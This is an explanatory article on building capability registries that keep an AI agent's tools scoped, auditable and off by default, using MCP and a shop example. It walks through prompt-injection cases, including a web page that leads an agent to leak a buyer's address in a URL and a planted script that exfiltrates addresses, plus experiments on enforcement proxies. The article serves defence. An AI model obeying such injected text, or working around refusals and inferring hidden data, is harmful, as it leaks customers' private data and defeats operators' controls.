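# Capability registries for AI agents: keeping tools scoped, reversible, auditable, pausable and off by default

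## What a capability registry is, and the security ideas behind it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call by name with arguments, such as `issue_refund(order, amount)`. A capability registry is the authoritative list of an organisation's tools, the properties of each tool, and the agents and people who may use it. Ordinary software checks the registry before every call and refuses any call the registry does not permit.

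Builders of such registries want every tool to have five properties. A scoped tool works only within set limits on which records it can use, how much money it can spend, how many calls it can make an hour and how long its access lasts. With a reversible tool, the operator knows before the call how to undo the effect or at least offset it, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. An auditable tool leaves a record of every call, from which an outsider can work out who asked, which rule allowed it and what happened next. A person can suspend a pausable tool, end its work or withdraw the permission behind it without the model's cooperation. A tool that is off by default does nothing until someone has reviewed it and switched it on.

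### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format. The program around the model reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another call or a final answer. This cycle is the agent loop, and a long task can repeat it hundreds of times. If a call fails, for example because a date is in the wrong format, the program returns the error message as the result and the model can try again.

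Take an online shop whose customer-service agent has six tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `search_orders` | Finds orders and the customer details that go with them |
| `fetch_page` | Retrieves a web page and returns its text |
| `edit_note` | Changes the staff note on a customer's record |
| `issue_refund` | Pays money back to a customer for an order |
| `send_email` | Sends a message to an email address |
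| `delete_account` | Removes a customer's account |

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model proposes `search_orders` with the customer's email address, and the program runs the search and returns the order. The model then proposes `issue_refund` with that order and an amount of $30, and the program pays the refund. Finally, a call to `send_email` confirms the refund.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes a reference architecture for running agents whose whole design is based on treating the model's output as a proposal rather than a command, because a model can be wrong, can be influenced by an attacker, and can answer the same question differently twice. An enforcement point decides whether each call goes ahead. It is ordinary, non-AI software that every call must pass through, and it allows, holds or refuses the call using rules supplied by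 the registry. This software need not have the model's faults, and it can return the same verdict every time it is given the same call and the same rules.

Much agent software connects to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 and that is now under the Linux Foundation. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million in the same month a year earlier. Downloads overstate use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but that alone can't easily explain growth of nearly eightfold in a year.

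In MCP, a server offers tools, and a host is the application that runs the model and forwards its calls. The shop might have one server for its order database, another for email and a third for the web. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, a server should not have access to the whole conversation or to the other servers, and the host is responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent. This split is practical because the host handles both the call that reads the order database and the call that sends the email. The email server receives only a message and an address, with nothing to show that the text came from the database.

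Two kinds of message matter for a registry. The host sends `tools/list` to get the names, descriptions and arguments of a server's tools, and `tools/call` to have the server run one of them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them on its own initiative. The same document states that a human should always be able to deny a call, but "should" marks a recommendation in specifications, so a host can leave the human out and still conform.

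### When a read sends data out

An effector is a tool that changes something outside the agent or sends information out. In the shop, `edit_note`, `issue_refund`, `send_email` and `delete_account` are clearly effectors. `fetch_page` is also one, because requesting a page sends information out, but builders who sort tools into "reads" and "writes" tend to class it as a read.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model may follow them. The operator's instructions, the customer's message and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text, and it cannot reliably tell who wrote what. Suppose a customer sends a shop's agent a link to a product review, and the page contains a line telling AI assistants to look up the most recent order and then open a second page, whose URL must end with the buyer's name and home address. The model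 calls `search_orders`, builds the URL and calls `fetch_page`. This request sends the full URL to the attacker's server, which records the buyer's details in its log. The attack works even if the second page is blank, and it changes nothing in the shop's systems.

MCP lets servers attach labels, called annotations, to their own tools. A server could accurately label `fetch_page` "read-only", because that annotation concerns whether a tool modifies its environment, and `fetch_page` doesn't. A different annotation covers contact with the outside world, so a host that checks only the read-only annotation may allow the call without asking anyone.

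The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. In a March post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) used the idea to argue that risk belongs to the whole session rather than to any one tool. The post cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry with two ordinary tools, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. Two of the shop's tools are also enough, because `fetch_page` both brings in untrusted text and carries data out, and `search_orders` supplies the private data. A registry that rates tools one at a time will miss this risk, so it has to consider which tools an agent has together.

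As a defence, Model Context Protocol recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before the call. This helps when an attentive employee is watching the screen and can read the stolen data, but it does little for a shop agent that works overnight, or against an attacker who asks the model to scramble the data first. Sharma and Shah would instead class network access as a tool with side effects and send all of it through a controlled gateway, with direct connections allowed only with someone's approval. This costs more to run, but it does not depend on anybody noticing a strange web address.

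### Catalogues and registries

In this field, "registry" can mean either a catalogue that helps people and agents find tools or a capability registry, which grants or withholds permission to use them. People who confuse the two grant permissions by accident.

The official MCP Registry is a catalogue of information about publicly available servers. Model Context Protocol (2025) launched it to standardise how servers are "distributed and discovered", and the working group that runs it describes it as an "open catalog" in its charter (Model Context Protocol). Under Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, the maintainers will not remove servers for having bugs or security vulnerabilities, and they leave stricter selection to sub-registries built by other organisations. This policy is defensible for a catalogue, since one central team could hardly vet everything the public submits, but it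 means that a listing is no evidence of safety. A company's own sub-registry, with stricter criteria, is still a catalogue unless software refuses calls to tools that are not on it.

Suppose the shop builds a second agent, which only tells customers where their parcels are. Its developer connects it to the servers the company already runs. On start-up, the host sends each server a `tools/list` request and copies the responses into the model's input. The parcel agent now has six tools, although it needs only `search_orders`. Nobody decided that it should be able to delete accounts, but a call to `delete_account` will succeed because the host forwards calls to any listed tool and the servers accept the host's credentials.

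The grant also grows when an engineer adds a tool to an MCP server, even if nobody changes the agent. The server can notify its clients that its tool list has changed, and they then fetch the new list, so every connected agent can have the new tool within hours.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows a server to tailor its list of tools to the authorization that comes with the request, so that the parcel agent would see one tool and the service agent six. But this is optional, and according to the March post, most client software still treats any installed server as trusted and draws no further distinctions.

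A model can call a tool that has been left off its list, perhaps because the name appeared in an old support ticket. The host or the server therefore has to check each call at `tools/call` and refuse those that aren't allowed. Otherwise, a server that has the tool and accepts the credentials will run it. Shortening the list still helps, because a model is less likely to try a tool it hasn't seen.

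### Least privilege, safe defaults and complete mediation

These ideas are already familiar in computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and a capability registry relies mainly on three of them.

Least privilege holds that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The idea is slightly older than the paper, and Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Under this principle, the parcel agent gets only `search_orders`, so an attacker who takes control of the agent gains only that permission.

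The principle of fail-safe defaults holds that access should be denied unless someone has granted it. An organization can apply this by keeping a list of permitted tools, so that agents can't use a new tool until someone adds it. With a list of forbidden tools, agents could use the new tool until someone thought to forbid it. Either list will be incomplete, but a missing permission usually results in a complaint from a colleague whose agent doesn't work, which is safer than the incident that a missing prohibition can lead to.

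Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. For an agent, this means checking every call in a session, not just the first, and covering indirect routes to an object. If the shop's agent also had a tool for running arbitrary code, and the database password were in a file on the same machine, the agent could delete accounts without calling `delete_account`, and the registry would not stop it. Sharma and Shah therefore want operating-system and network controls to force all traffic through the checks, instead of trusting developers to route it there.

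*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) observes that coding agents routinely reverse the safe default. Once installed, an agent inherits the user's access to files, credentials and the network, and then reads text from strangers. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) judged that, across computing, least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". That is a problem for registries, which depend on complete mediation more than on anything else, because carefully limiting a permission does little good if calls can bypass the check.

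The July 2026 version of the protocol makes the checking easier. Its new "stateless" core has no sessions, and every request carries its own credentials (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can no longer check a caller once at the start of a connection and accept later requests on that basis.

### Capabilities as permissions that can travel

The word "capability" comes from research at MIT in the mid-1960s, when computers had begun to run many people's programs at once. In a design from 1966, each running computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a block of memory or a device, and specified whether the computation could read, write or execute it. An attempt to use anything outside the list stopped the program and alerted whatever had started it. A computation could start a subordinate one and pass it some of its own capabilities, optionally with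 fewer rights, so that the subordinate might run a piece of code but not read it. The parent computation could not pass on rights it lacked, and it could take back the capabilities it had given.

Saltzer and Schroeder later defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" whose holder needs no further proof of authority. They contrasted it with an access control list, which sits with the object and names everyone who may use it. A guest list at a door works in the second way and a theatre ticket in the first. For agents, a capability is permission to use a given tool on given resources within given limits. (MCP documents also use the word for a feature that a client or server supports, which is a different thing and grants nothing.)

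Tickets suit agents because agents delegate work. If the service agent hands a refund to a helper agent, it can pass on permission to refund one order up to $30 instead of sharing a login that can refund anything.

Capabilities also help with an old problem that Hegelich and colleagues see in today's agents. In 1988 Norm Hardy described the "confused deputy", a program that acts for two masters, holds authority from each and cannot keep the two apart. The shop's agent acts for the shop, which gave it access to every order, and in effect for anyone whose text it reads. Hardy's remedy was to have whoever makes a request supply the permission along with the name of the thing requested. If a customer's session carries a capability only for that customer's own orders, an injected instruction to fetch a stranger's order fails even if the model tries to follow it. The remedy limits the damage but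 doesn't prevent all of it, because an injected instruction can still leak the customer's own order.

Some MCP servers keep something between calls, such as a shopping basket, and return an identifier for the model to include in later calls. Model Context Protocol warns that where a server authenticates its callers, this identifier "is a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's right to the basket each time. Where a server does not identify its callers, anyone who knows the identifier can use the basket. The identifier is then a capability, and the server has to make it hard to guess and let it expire.

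Tickets and checks share the weakness of evaluating one call at a time. Sharma and Shah concede that individually permitted actions can do harm in combination, and that catching this requires rules based on the history of calls. For example, an agent allowed to refund up to $30 per order can empty an account through repeated refunds that are each within the limit.

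## What a tool's record contains and what enforces it

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server lists each tool's name, description and arguments, but the protocol has no standard fields for who may use the tool, how much they may do with it or how to undo the result. An organisation that wants to control those things has to write them down itself, and they belong in the tool's registry record.

Sharma and Shah want a record to list the tool's name and version, its inputs, its class of side effect, the permissions it needs, its rate limits, the checks to run before and after a call, and what to log. A record for the shop's refund tool might look like the one below, which is based on their list and adds a few entries, such as the tool's status and how to undo a refund.

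| Field | Entry for `issue_refund` |
|---|---|
| Name | `orders/issue_refund` |
| Version | 3 |
| Status | On (each new version starts off) |
| Inputs | `order`: "ORD-" and eight digits; `amount`: a whole number of US cents from 1 to 10,000; no other arguments |
| Side effect | Pays money to a customer; sends the order number and amount to the payment company |
| Undo | No restoration; the shop can ask the customer to pay again |
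| Permission needed | "Refund" on the order in the call |
| Limits | 20 calls an hour and $500 a day for each agent |
| Checks before | The order belongs to the customer in this session; all refunds together stay within the price paid |
| Approval | A member of staff, above $50 |
| Access | A credential that can only create refunds; network access to the payment company only |
| Output | Refund number, order, amount and status; nothing else |
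| Checks after | Order and amount match the call; status is "accepted" |
| Log | Agent, customer, arguments, rule applied and result; never card details |

MCP tool names are meant to be unique only within a server, so two servers can both offer a tool called `search`, and server names may not be unique either. If the registry granted permission by the name `search` alone, the permission would apply to any server's `search` tool. The shop therefore adds its own prefix, here `orders`. It also assigns a version number, which MCP tool definitions lack. Each version gets its own record because an engineer can change what a tool does without changing its name.

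The input schema checks the form of the arguments. If it required only text, it would accept anything as an order number, and if it allowed extra arguments, the model could pass values nobody had reviewed. Using whole cents avoids rounding and also allows amounts to be copied into HTTP headers. Since July, MCP requests sent over HTTP carry the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can "route and authorize" without reading the body of the request. A server can have chosen arguments copied into headers too, but only if they are text, true-or-false values or whole numbers, so an amount can be sent as 3000 cents but not as a decimal 30.00. A gateway that relies on the headers has to check that they match the body, or a caller could put a small refund in the header and a large one in the body.

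Separately from the schema, the record lists checks to run before the call: whether the order belongs to the customer who is asking, and whether the shop has already refunded it. A schema can't verify either one, because those facts are in the shop's own data.

The limits in the record apply to every agent, and each agent's capability can tighten them. In Sharma and Shah's design, a capability can also set when it is valid and require a person's approval. The service agent might be allowed to issue refunds of up to $50, on weekdays, until the end of the month.

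The output entry often takes the most work. MCP lets a server declare a schema for its results, but few do. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which 234 had an output schema. For the rest, someone has to write the schema and keep it in line with what the server returns.

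### One call, step by step

The shop owes the customer with the broken kettle $30. The model proposes `issue_refund` with the right order number and an amount of "$30".

The enforcement point checks the call against the input schema and refuses it because the amount must be a whole number of cents. It returns an error, and the model tries again with 3000. At this stage the enforcement point also normalises the call, converting it to one standard form, and forwards that form to the tool. If it forwarded a different form from the one it checked, the tool could parse an odd spelling differently and act on an unchecked call.

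The enforcement point then looks up the agent's capability and runs the record's policy checks on the order. It takes the agent's identity from the platform that runs the agent, because the model could write any name into the arguments. Sharma and Shah treat a case as ambiguous and refuse it if the rules conflict or nobody has finished classifying the tool.

The risk check covers dangers such as sensitive data leaving the company. This refund passes easily because it sends out only an order number and an amount, whereas `send_email` would need much closer inspection because it sends free text. The budget check comes next. The agent has made 13 refunds this hour and paid out $440 today, so another $30 fits. The enforcement point has to reserve that $30 before the payment runs. Otherwise, two calls that arrive together could both be approved against the same remaining $60 and exceed the budget.

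The tool then runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that has only the credential and network access listed in the record. The credential stays in the sandbox and never enters the model's context, so no injected instruction can get the model to repeat it.

Suppose the payment company's reply includes the last four digits of the customer's card. The record doesn't list them as output, so the enforcement point removes them before the model reads the reply. It also compares the amount paid with the amount requested. This check comes too late to stop a wrong payment, but it can raise an alarm and block the next one.

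Finally, the enforcement point writes a log entry with a code for the rule that decided the case. Sharma and Shah also want an entry for every refusal and every held call, written before the agent gets another turn. They would refuse calls with side effects whenever the log or the policy service is down. The enforcement point therefore has to check that the log is working before the payment, even though it writes the final entry afterward.

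### Why the model stays outside the trusted part

A system's "trusted computing base" consists of the parts that have to work correctly for its guarantees to hold. Sharma and Shah include the policy engine, the capability checks, the sandbox controls and the log. They exclude the language model and any search, summarising or classifying software that shares its faults.

Injected text that leads a model to propose a bad refund can also lead it to approve that refund. A second model has the same weakness if it reads the same text. Asking a model whether a refund looks reasonable might still catch something that no rule anticipates.

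Some checks need judgement. Ordinary code can compare two amounts, but it can't reliably tell whether an email gives away something confidential. Sharma and Shah accept that such checks may depend on a fallible classifier, and ask only that the response to each result be fixed. A cautious builder would also let the classifier block or hold a call, but never allow one that the rules forbid. An attacker who fools the classifier can then do only what the rules already permit.

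Sharma and Shah present a design but no test results. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes working open-source software with the same division between what the model proposes and what the host authorises, but does not claim a formal guarantee of safety. The experiment by Millstone and colleagues is the most useful evidence that this division makes a difference.

### A test of the boundary

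Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda Data, which has a production version of the enforcement point they tested. They released a simplified version, a proxy that sits between the agent's tools and the systems behind them. The proxy can permit, refuse or hold a call. It can also change what passes through, for example by narrowing a search to one team's records or removing fields from the reply.

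The proxy applies two sets of rules. The data owner's rules limit what any agent may do, and an agent's builder can add rules that narrow this further. The paper proves that the builder's rules can never loosen the owner's and that the order of the rules does not affect the resulting plan. The proof assumes that every call goes through the proxy and that the software correctly translates calls into the policy's terms.

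The experiment used 71 tasks on imitations of Jira, which tracks work on projects, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each of the 17 combinations of model and set-up was run three times on every task, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison was between agents with no data-handling rules, agents with six rules in their prompt, and agents with the same six rules plus the proxy.

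| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Final answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Agent did the task | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did the task safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

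The rules in the prompt made the agents reveal less in their final answers, but by then the data had usually reached the model. Some scenarios had many more variants than others. When Millstone and colleagues weighted the scenarios equally, the proxy reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), which is a large effect, though smaller than it appears from the table.

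They also tried having a second model review the agent's answers. On Sonnet, failures occurred in 58.6% of trials with the reviewer and in none with the proxy. The reviewer saw each answer only after the tools had run, too late to keep data from the agent or reverse a change.

The fall in completed tasks is a drawback, though the experiment can't show how large it would be in ordinary work. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something the proxy was supposed to refuse or hold, and all twelve count as not done. Only five tasks needed no intervention, and agents completed 90% of those. They completed 71.7% of the 54 tasks where the proxy altered the exchange and let it continue. An AI judge decided whether the agent had done each task. A second judge gave lower figures but found the same pattern.

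In another comparison, 46.7% of Sonnet's trials were free of failures when controls covered calls and which records came back, but not the fields inside those records. Removing protected fields raised this to 69.4%. Masking whole values and restricting which fields an agent could write brought it to 88.6%, and masking sensitive patterns in free text brought it to 100%. A registry that only allows or refuses calls, with no entry for output, would lack much of this protection.

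The proxy couldn't stop agents from inferring hidden data. In four answers, the agent gave an exact email address that the model had never received, which it had built from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent repeatedly searched a hidden email field with different guesses and learned about its contents from the number of matches. All four models are now old. A stronger model still couldn't read a field that the proxy had removed, but it might well be better at inferring its contents.

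Enforcing a limit also depends on the software behind the proxy. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the imitation systems' search function mishandled the combined query, and in 65 of them it searched more widely than it should have. Excluding all 116 trials barely changed the result, but the same fault in a real database would undo a limit that the proxy had applied correctly.

### Hints and contracts

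Someone filling in the side-effect entry may want to copy it from the MCP server, which can describe a tool's side effects with four yes-or-no annotations. These annotations are optional, and the specification defines them as hints.

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed if missing | Possible use by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation |
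| `destructiveHint` | If the tool makes changes, can they do more than add things? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Can the host safely repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside systems or people? | Yes | Treat the output as untrusted |

By default, a host should assume that an unlabelled tool can destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. According to the Model Context Protocol's March post, hosts differ in how strictly they follow these defaults.

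The hints were controversial from the start because a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. In reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be useful if it were reliable. But he wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the display title. The compromise was to call all the annotations hints, have clients distrust them by default and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

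The documentation for programmers is closer to Hosmer's view. Model Context Protocol's *Variable ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for the TypeScript developer kit, tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. The protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* repeats the warning for C#.

A careful host loses little by following that advice. Every default is already the cautious answer, so a server's label either repeats what the host would assume anyway or gives it a reason to be less cautious. A dishonest server gains only from the second kind, and a host that ignores all labels loses some convenience but no safety.

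The March post proposes asking of each new annotation, "Is it a hint or a contract?" If a label is useful only when it is true, the guarantee has to come from something that enforces it, such as access control or the software that runs the tool. If the shop lets `search_orders` run without approval because its server labels it read-only, the shop is treating a hint as a contract. It could instead give the tool a database login that cannot write, so that an attempted change would fail even if the label were wrong. The label can still be a first suggestion for whoever reviews the tool, as long as the enforcement point uses the reviewer's entry.

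The hints are the same today as in March. Model Context Protocol's list of changes for the July 2026 revision includes looser rules for input and output schemas but nothing on tool annotations. In April, the protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group, which can only make recommendations, to discuss four draft proposals, including labels for trust and sensitivity and a way to check a call before running it. In late November, none of the four was among the accepted or final proposals in the protocol's index. They may still be under review, or they may have lapsed, since a proposal without a sponsor closes after six months, according to the protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*. Either way, anyone building a registry now has to work with the four existing hints.

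### What servers actually declare

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted how servers use the hints. They copied the official MCP Registry on July 27, 2026, when it listed 18,688 distinct servers, and excluded about half because these had no remote address and would have required installing software. They sent a `tools/list` request to the other 9,234 without logging in, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They didn't call any of the tools, so the census covers what servers declare, not what their tools do.

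Of all the tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four, but one publisher raised both figures. It accounted for 45.0% of the tools, and every one of its 44,227 tools had all four hints. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% had at least one hint and 30.3% had all four.

Much of that publisher's labelling looks copied from a template. One combination of labels (read-only, not destructive, safe to repeat, open to the outside world) covered 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when Trofimov and Novikov excluded that publisher. The labels may still be accurate, but they are poor evidence that anyone considered each tool separately.

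Of the hints, the one about destruction matters most for a side-effect entry. Servers set it on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools were also labeled read-only, which makes the hint irrelevant. Only 12.9% of all tools had a label that distinguished destructive changes from harmless additions, and 3.1% were labeled as able to destroy something. Excluding the large publisher hardly changes these two figures.

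The 12.9% is a share of all tools, including many that are read-only and don't need this hint. It therefore doesn't measure how many risky tools have proper labels, and the census can't show how many unlabelled tools make changes. A better measure of the work left for a registry's reviewers is the share of tools with no hints at all, which was 26.0% overall and 47.2% outside the large publisher.

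Even complete and accurate labels would leave most of the refund record blank. They would mark `issue_refund` as a tool that makes changes, is unsafe to repeat and deals with an outside company, which are already the host's defaults for an unlabelled tool. The same three labels fit `send_email`, so the host can't use them to determine which of the two tools spends money.

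## Admitting new tools switched off

A server's labels can't show whether a tool spends money, so someone has to find out before an agent uses it. Until then, the tool's status in the registry is "off". Sharma and Shah point out that agents' tools can appear, change or disappear while the agents are running, so they want a privileged process to classify each newly discovered tool and attach its scopes, checks and logging rules before use. The process has to be privileged because otherwise an agent could admit its own tools without anyone's permission.

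Suppose the shop wants to collect faulty goods from customers' homes. A delivery company offers an MCP server with a tool called `book_pickup`, which takes an order number, an address, a date and a note for the driver. Each pickup costs the shop $8. The shop can admit the tool in eight steps, starting with discovery.

### Finding the tool and its publisher

A host can fetch a tool's definition with `tools/list` without calling the tool, as Trofimov and Novikov did for thousands of servers. If the shop's host copies the definition straight into the model's input, the service agent can book pickups that afternoon, even though nobody has decided that it should. The host can instead file the definition as a draft record, which someone then has to review. A useful tool may wait for weeks this way, but the delay is worth it for anything that spends money.

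Discovery can itself do damage when the server is a package that runs on the shop's computers. The package has to start before it can list its tools, and its code can then immediately read files and passwords. The shop should therefore start it in a sandbox with no credentials or network access.

The next step is to identify the publisher. The delivery company has its own server, and a volunteer has published another that connects to the same service. The company has a contract with the shop, while the volunteer's code may be open to inspection and have features that the official server lacks. But using the volunteer's server would mean trusting a stranger with the shop's account key. The danger is a lookalike server that books every pickup correctly but also copies every address. An employee can avoid this by following the link in the delivery company's documentation instead of searching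 a catalogue.

### Pinning the version

Pinning a tool means approving one exact version and refusing all others. For a package, the shop records the version number and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. The shop has to do the same for every package the tool depends on, since a change to any of them can alter the tool too.

Accepting updates automatically brings in security fixes within hours, but it also lets the publisher, or anyone who steals the publisher's account, run new code on the shop's systems. Pinning can leave the shop using a version with a known security hole because nobody has approved the fix. A builder who pins versions therefore needs a fast review process for security fixes, in which the reviewer reads only what has changed.

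The shop can't pin the code of a remote server, because that code runs on someone else's computers. It can hash the definition the server returns, which will reveal a new argument or a reworded description. But the delivery company could start sharing addresses with advertisers without changing the definition. The shop can run its own copy of the server if the publisher offers one, or ask for a contract that requires notice of changes. Otherwise, it has to rely on limits it enforces itself.

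### Classifying effects and naming an owner

A reviewer then lists what the tool does. Copying the server's annotations takes seconds but leaves out most of what matters. The reviewer learns much more by reading the code, but this can take hours and is often impossible for a remote server. A reasonable compromise is to assume the worst about every effect and review only where someone wants a less cautious entry.

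`book_pickup` spends money and gives a home address to an outside company. The note for the driver is free text, so an injected instruction could make the agent put another customer's details in it. A reviewer who thinks of the tool as "logistics" could easily miss this risk. The shop can remove the note from the input schema or replace it with a few fixed choices, such as "ring the bell". Later testing covers whether the tool does only what its description claims.

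Each tool also needs an owner, who sets its scopes and answers for its use. The returns manager is a better owner than the engineers who run the registry, because the manager knows what a normal week of pickups looks like and pays the bill, and so will notice a strange pattern sooner. The advantage of having the engineers own every tool is that someone would always respond to an alarm. Ownership usually fails when the owner changes jobs and warnings go to a mailbox nobody reads. The registry can prevent this by switching a tool off if its owner leaves and nobody takes over by a set date.

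### Trial, first agent and wider use

The delivery company has a test system that accepts bookings but sends no drivers. The shop can use it with made-up customers to try wrong addresses, repeated bookings and dates in the past. A trial on the live system would be more realistic, because test systems often leave out side effects, such as a text to the customer after each booking. The shop can start with the test system and then have an employee book a few real pickups from their own home. The test environment should have no live credentials and no network route to the live service, so that a test agent can't send fifty drivers to real addresses.

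The shop then enables the tool for the service agent alone, with a limit of five pickups a day. Enabling it everywhere would reveal rare faults sooner, but a single agent with this limit can waste at most $40 a day, and any odd effect is easy to trace. The reviewer also has to consider the tool alongside the agent's other tools, because a tool that was harmless in the trial may complete the lethal trifecta once this agent has it.

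To widen the tool's use, the shop can raise the limits or add agents. Doing both at once is quicker, but if errors then increase, nobody will know which change caused the increase. The shop should also decide in advance what standard the tool must meet before widening its use. A short trial proves less than people tend to expect. If each pickup has the same independent chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of 200 pickups without an error is (1 − *p*)^200. This is still 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so a clean run of 200 can't rule out an error rate that would cause about 15 mistakes in a month of 1,000 pickups. The calculation also leaves out attackers, who look for the rare case that fails.

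Agents can also gradually accumulate permissions that nobody removes. If each grant has an expiry date, unused permissions lapse unless someone asks to keep them.

### What "off" can mean

A tool that is off must have no real effect, but a registry can achieve this in different ways.

| Form of "off" | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the model's view | An unreviewed description can't influence the model | Nobody learns how often agents would have used the tool |
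| Visible but refused | The log shows demand, and the agent can refer the customer to a colleague | The agent wastes calls and may look for a way around the refusal |
| Simulated | Staff can test a whole task without real effects | Someone has to build the imitation, and people may believe its results |

A new tool should be left out of the list the model sees, because its description is text from an outsider that the model would read as input. The enforcement point still has to refuse calls to it. Showing the tool but refusing calls makes more sense once someone has reviewed the description, for instance when the shop suspends pickups over a holiday. The refusal should then include an alternative for the agent, such as passing the request to the returns desk.

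Simulation is suitable only for trials. If the shop used it with real customers, the agent would receive an invented booking number and promise a driver on Tuesday when none had been booked.

### When an approved tool changes

A dishonest server could change a tool without notifying its clients, so the host has to fetch the definition again at regular intervals and compare its hash with the approved one. Between checks, the host should give the model the approved copy of the description. Otherwise, a publisher could send new instructions to every connected agent by editing the server's copy.

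When the hashes differ, the registry creates a new version with the status "off". The old version of a package can keep running while someone reviews the new one. With a remote server, the old version may no longer exist, in which case the shop has to choose between suspending the tool and using the new version before anyone has reviewed it. Suspending it could halt every pickup because the publisher corrected a spelling mistake. Continuing to use it risks missing a change in behaviour behind the new wording. The shop might accept that risk for a tool that looks up public holidays, but not for one that spends money or handles addresses. The shop should suspend any tool whose arguments have changed, since the approved schema no longer matches what the server accepts.

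### Tools that an agent finds or writes

An agent may find a tool while working, for example by searching a public catalogue for a way to translate a customer's message. It can file a draft record and explain why the tool would help, but a reviewer should check its account of what the tool does, which probably comes from the publisher's description. A company can approve a group of tools in advance, such as tools that come from a known publisher and run without credentials or network access. The agent then doesn't have to wait for approval, and the sandbox limits the harm a bad tool can do, although the tool's output could still contain injected instructions.

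Agents that can run code write small programs for themselves, such as a script that turns a courier's invoice into a table. A script that runs in the agent's existing sandbox gives the agent no new power, so reviewing it would only cause delay. A script needs review when it gets a credential or network access, or when another agent can call it.

Suppose a malicious web page leads one agent to save a helper script called `format_address`, which also sends each address to an attacker. Nothing happens at first, because that agent's code runs without network access. If the service agent later runs the script with its wider permissions, it will send customers' addresses to the attacker. The registry should therefore pin saved scripts by their hashes and run each with only the permissions a reviewer gave it. Any edit, including one by the agent that wrote the script, creates a new version that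 starts switched off.

### Shells and other general tools

Before recording a tool as off, a reviewer has to check whether any tool that is still on can produce the same effect. For example, switching off `fetch_page` doesn't stop an agent from fetching pages if it still has a shell with network access, because a shell runs whatever command the agent types. Similarly, an agent can use a browser logged in as an employee to issue a refund without calling `issue_refund`.

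The safest choice is to have no shell. A customer-service agent can do without one, but a coding agent usually needs one. Its operator could allow only a list of approved commands, which is easy to set up and read. But if the list includes an interpreter for a language such as Python, the agent can use it to start other programs and open network connections. A sandbox that limits the shell's access to files, credentials and the network takes more work to set up, but its limits apply to every command. If the operator uses a sandbox, the shell's registry record should list everything the agent can reach from inside it.

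### How coding agents start out

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the default settings of 40 coding-agent harnesses, the programs that run a model and its tools. It checked each harness for ten security mechanisms, using source code and official documentation collected through August 2026. A "default-enforced" mechanism is on, and the user cannot disable it. A "configurable-off" mechanism is on until the user disables it, and an "opt-in" mechanism is off until the user enables it.

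Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 of the 400 combinations of harness and mechanism and was absent in 83. They couldn't settle the other 112. Of the 205, 109 were opt-in, 64 were configurable-off and 32 were default-enforced. The table combines the last two groups as "on at the start".

| Mechanism | Confirmed cases | Opt-in | On at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | 31 | 30 | 1 |
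| Auto-approve | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Permissions for MCP and other external tools | 29 | 7 | 22 |
| Audit logging | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| The other six mechanisms | 93 | 44 | 49 |
| All ten | 205 | 109 | 96 |

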